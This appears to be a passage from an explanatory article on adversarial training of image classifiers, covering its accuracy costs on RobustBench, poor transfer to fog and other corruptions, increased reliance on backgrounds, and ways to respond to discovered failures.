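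Adversarial training updates the weights as if the attacked images were fixed, even though the worst change to each image depends on those weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the change that maximizes the loss. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

Adversarial training with seven attack steps takes eight forward and backward passes per update instead of one. A single-step attack takes less computation, but when the permitted changes were large, networks trained on it had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Networks also needed to be large. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against projected gradient descent.

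### What robustness costs

In the 2017 experiments, a network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Results have improved much since then. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) is a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, most of them tested with AutoAttack. The table compares the leaderboard's top entries with the ordinary models also listed there. Attacks can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

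| Model | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, most robust | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The robust models here are almost as accurate on unaltered images as the ordinary ones, and more accurate on ImageNet, but the robust ImageNet model is a much larger and newer network than the ordinary one, a ResNet-50. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 among pairs with the same design.

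The best ordinary models in that comparison scored 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, about 6 and 12 points above the most robust models in the table. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the top entries may not reflect what developers could achieve now.

Whether the cost is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the ordinary model is right on a share $a$ of unaltered images and on no attacked ones, while the robust model is right on $b$ of the unaltered and $c$ of the attacked. If a share $q$ of all images are attacks, the two make equally many errors when

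$$(1-q)(a-b)=q\,c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=\frac{a-b}{a-b+c}$$

With 99.5%, 93.7% and 73.7%, the break-even share is about 7%. If attacks make up less than that share of a product's inputs, the ordinary model makes fewer errors overall. But if a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share falls to about 0.08%. Attack success rates alone can't determine which model to use, because they don't measure $q$ or the harm.

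### Other attacks, fog and noise

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) cites work in which adversarially trained models remained vulnerable to rotations and to ordinary image corruptions.

Some apparent carry-over may also result from weak tests. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against changes limited in size at each pixel and found that it also resisted changes limited by Euclidean length. They measured this with gradient attacks. In the Square Attack experiments, such attacks greatly overestimated a digit classifier's resistance to a kind of change it had not been trained on. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, attacks leaderboard models under three measures of size, on the grounds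 that testing with only one can hide worst-case failures.

Adversarial training has mixed results on natural corruptions such as blur, noise and bad weather. On 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) had already reported this problem with fog and low contrast. A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse differences in brightness, which fog reduces.

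Adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many corruptions. The ordinary model scored 73.5%, while three adversarially trained models scored between 76.8% and 82.8%, though differences in design and training data may explain part of the gain. Training aimed at corruptions worked better, with a top score of 92.8%. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network scored 36.1% on corrupted pictures, slightly below the 39.5% of a smaller ordinary network.

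Training on artificial corruptions, like training on gradient attacks, can produce narrow gains. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that training on one corruption usually did little to improve robustness to others, and that robustness to artificial corruptions did not carry over to real changes in the data.

The robustness that models gain from adversarial training can carry over to a new setting. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained models on several types of image and tested them on a type left out of training. The models still resisted attacks, and the result also held in a medical application.

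### Backgrounds

Many of the bugs that AdaVision users found came from spurious features, such as a worktop that led the classifier to predict a microwave. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed in theory and in experiments that adversarial training can make a model rely more on such features.

Suppose a simple linear model recognises cows from two features, the animal's shape and the background. In the training data, both features are +1 for a cow and −1 for anything else, so they always agree. The model could put a weight of 1 on shape and ignore the background, or put a weight of 0.5 on each. Both solutions give every training picture the same score, so ordinary accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

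An attacker who can change the features by a Euclidean length of $\epsilon$ can move the score by $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the weights:

$$\epsilon\sqrt{1^2+0^2}=\epsilon\qquad\text{or}\qquad \epsilon\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.71\,\epsilon$$

Adversarial training favours a model that uses the background as well as the shape. For a cow on a beach, the shape then contributes +1 and the background −1, so the score is zero and the model can't classify the image.

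If the limit applies to each feature separately, the attack moves the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is $\epsilon$ for both solutions. The background has an advantage only if its values vary on a larger scale. For example, if the background values are +3 and −3, a weight of one third on the background alone gives the same scores, and the attack can move them by only $\epsilon/3$.

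Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained models on five sets of images. These models relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, and the effect was larger in models trained against changes measured by Euclidean distance, as the theory predicts. This fits the earlier experiments on non-robust features. Adversarial training discourages models from using features that a small change can reverse, but a background can be hard to reverse and still be irrelevant to the right answer. Using adversarial training to repair the worktop bug could therefore make the bug worse.

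*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that a model that resists small changes to images does not necessarily group them as people do. The models tested included 17 robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench.

### Comparing the two kinds of training data

None of the studies described here trained one copy of a model on behavioural tests and another on gradient-found failures, then compared the two. The closest is *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020), which trained networks either on attacked images or on images with one of six natural distortions. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the natural distortions, while training on each natural distortion gave some protection against attacks. Elastic warping was among the best distortions to train on, improving results on every unseen distortion except random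 noise.

That result favours natural training data, but a distortion applied to every picture differs from a bug in a particular group of pictures. A direct comparison would train two copies of one model with the same number of examples and the same computing time, then test both on unseen bug groups, several kinds of attack and ordinary inputs. It would also need a third copy trained on plain extra data, since plain pictures accounted for half of AdaVision's gain.

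### Choosing a response

Findings are most likely to lead to a fix when a tester can describe them well enough to collect more examples. This is possible for negated sentences, bananas on worktops, and the outdated logos that phishing detectors missed. The fix for the logos was a longer list of reference logos, with no retraining. A gradient search can also supply such a description, as with "nobody" and the other words common in contradictions, and the same kind of repair might work there.

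An invisible change that makes a model label one photo of a lighthouse as a teapot is much less useful to a developer trying to repair the model. Training on that image would leave the model vulnerable to countless similar changes to other images, and full adversarial training still leaves errors on 26% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 40% of attacked ImageNet images. For most products, such a result is better used as a measure of exposure to attack, to help decide how much an attacker could gain and whether protection is worthwhile.

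Some failures are easier to deal with outside the model. Retraining a sign classifier would not necessarily stop a car's sign reader from freezing. A company that sells a decision model could withhold the probabilities that guide an attacker's search. Gao and colleagues give the example of driving models that fail in unusual weather, where a developer who knows about the failure can restrict when the system operates. *Unadversarial Examples* (2020) explores another option for developers who control what the camera sees, which is to design objects that vision models recognise more reliably.
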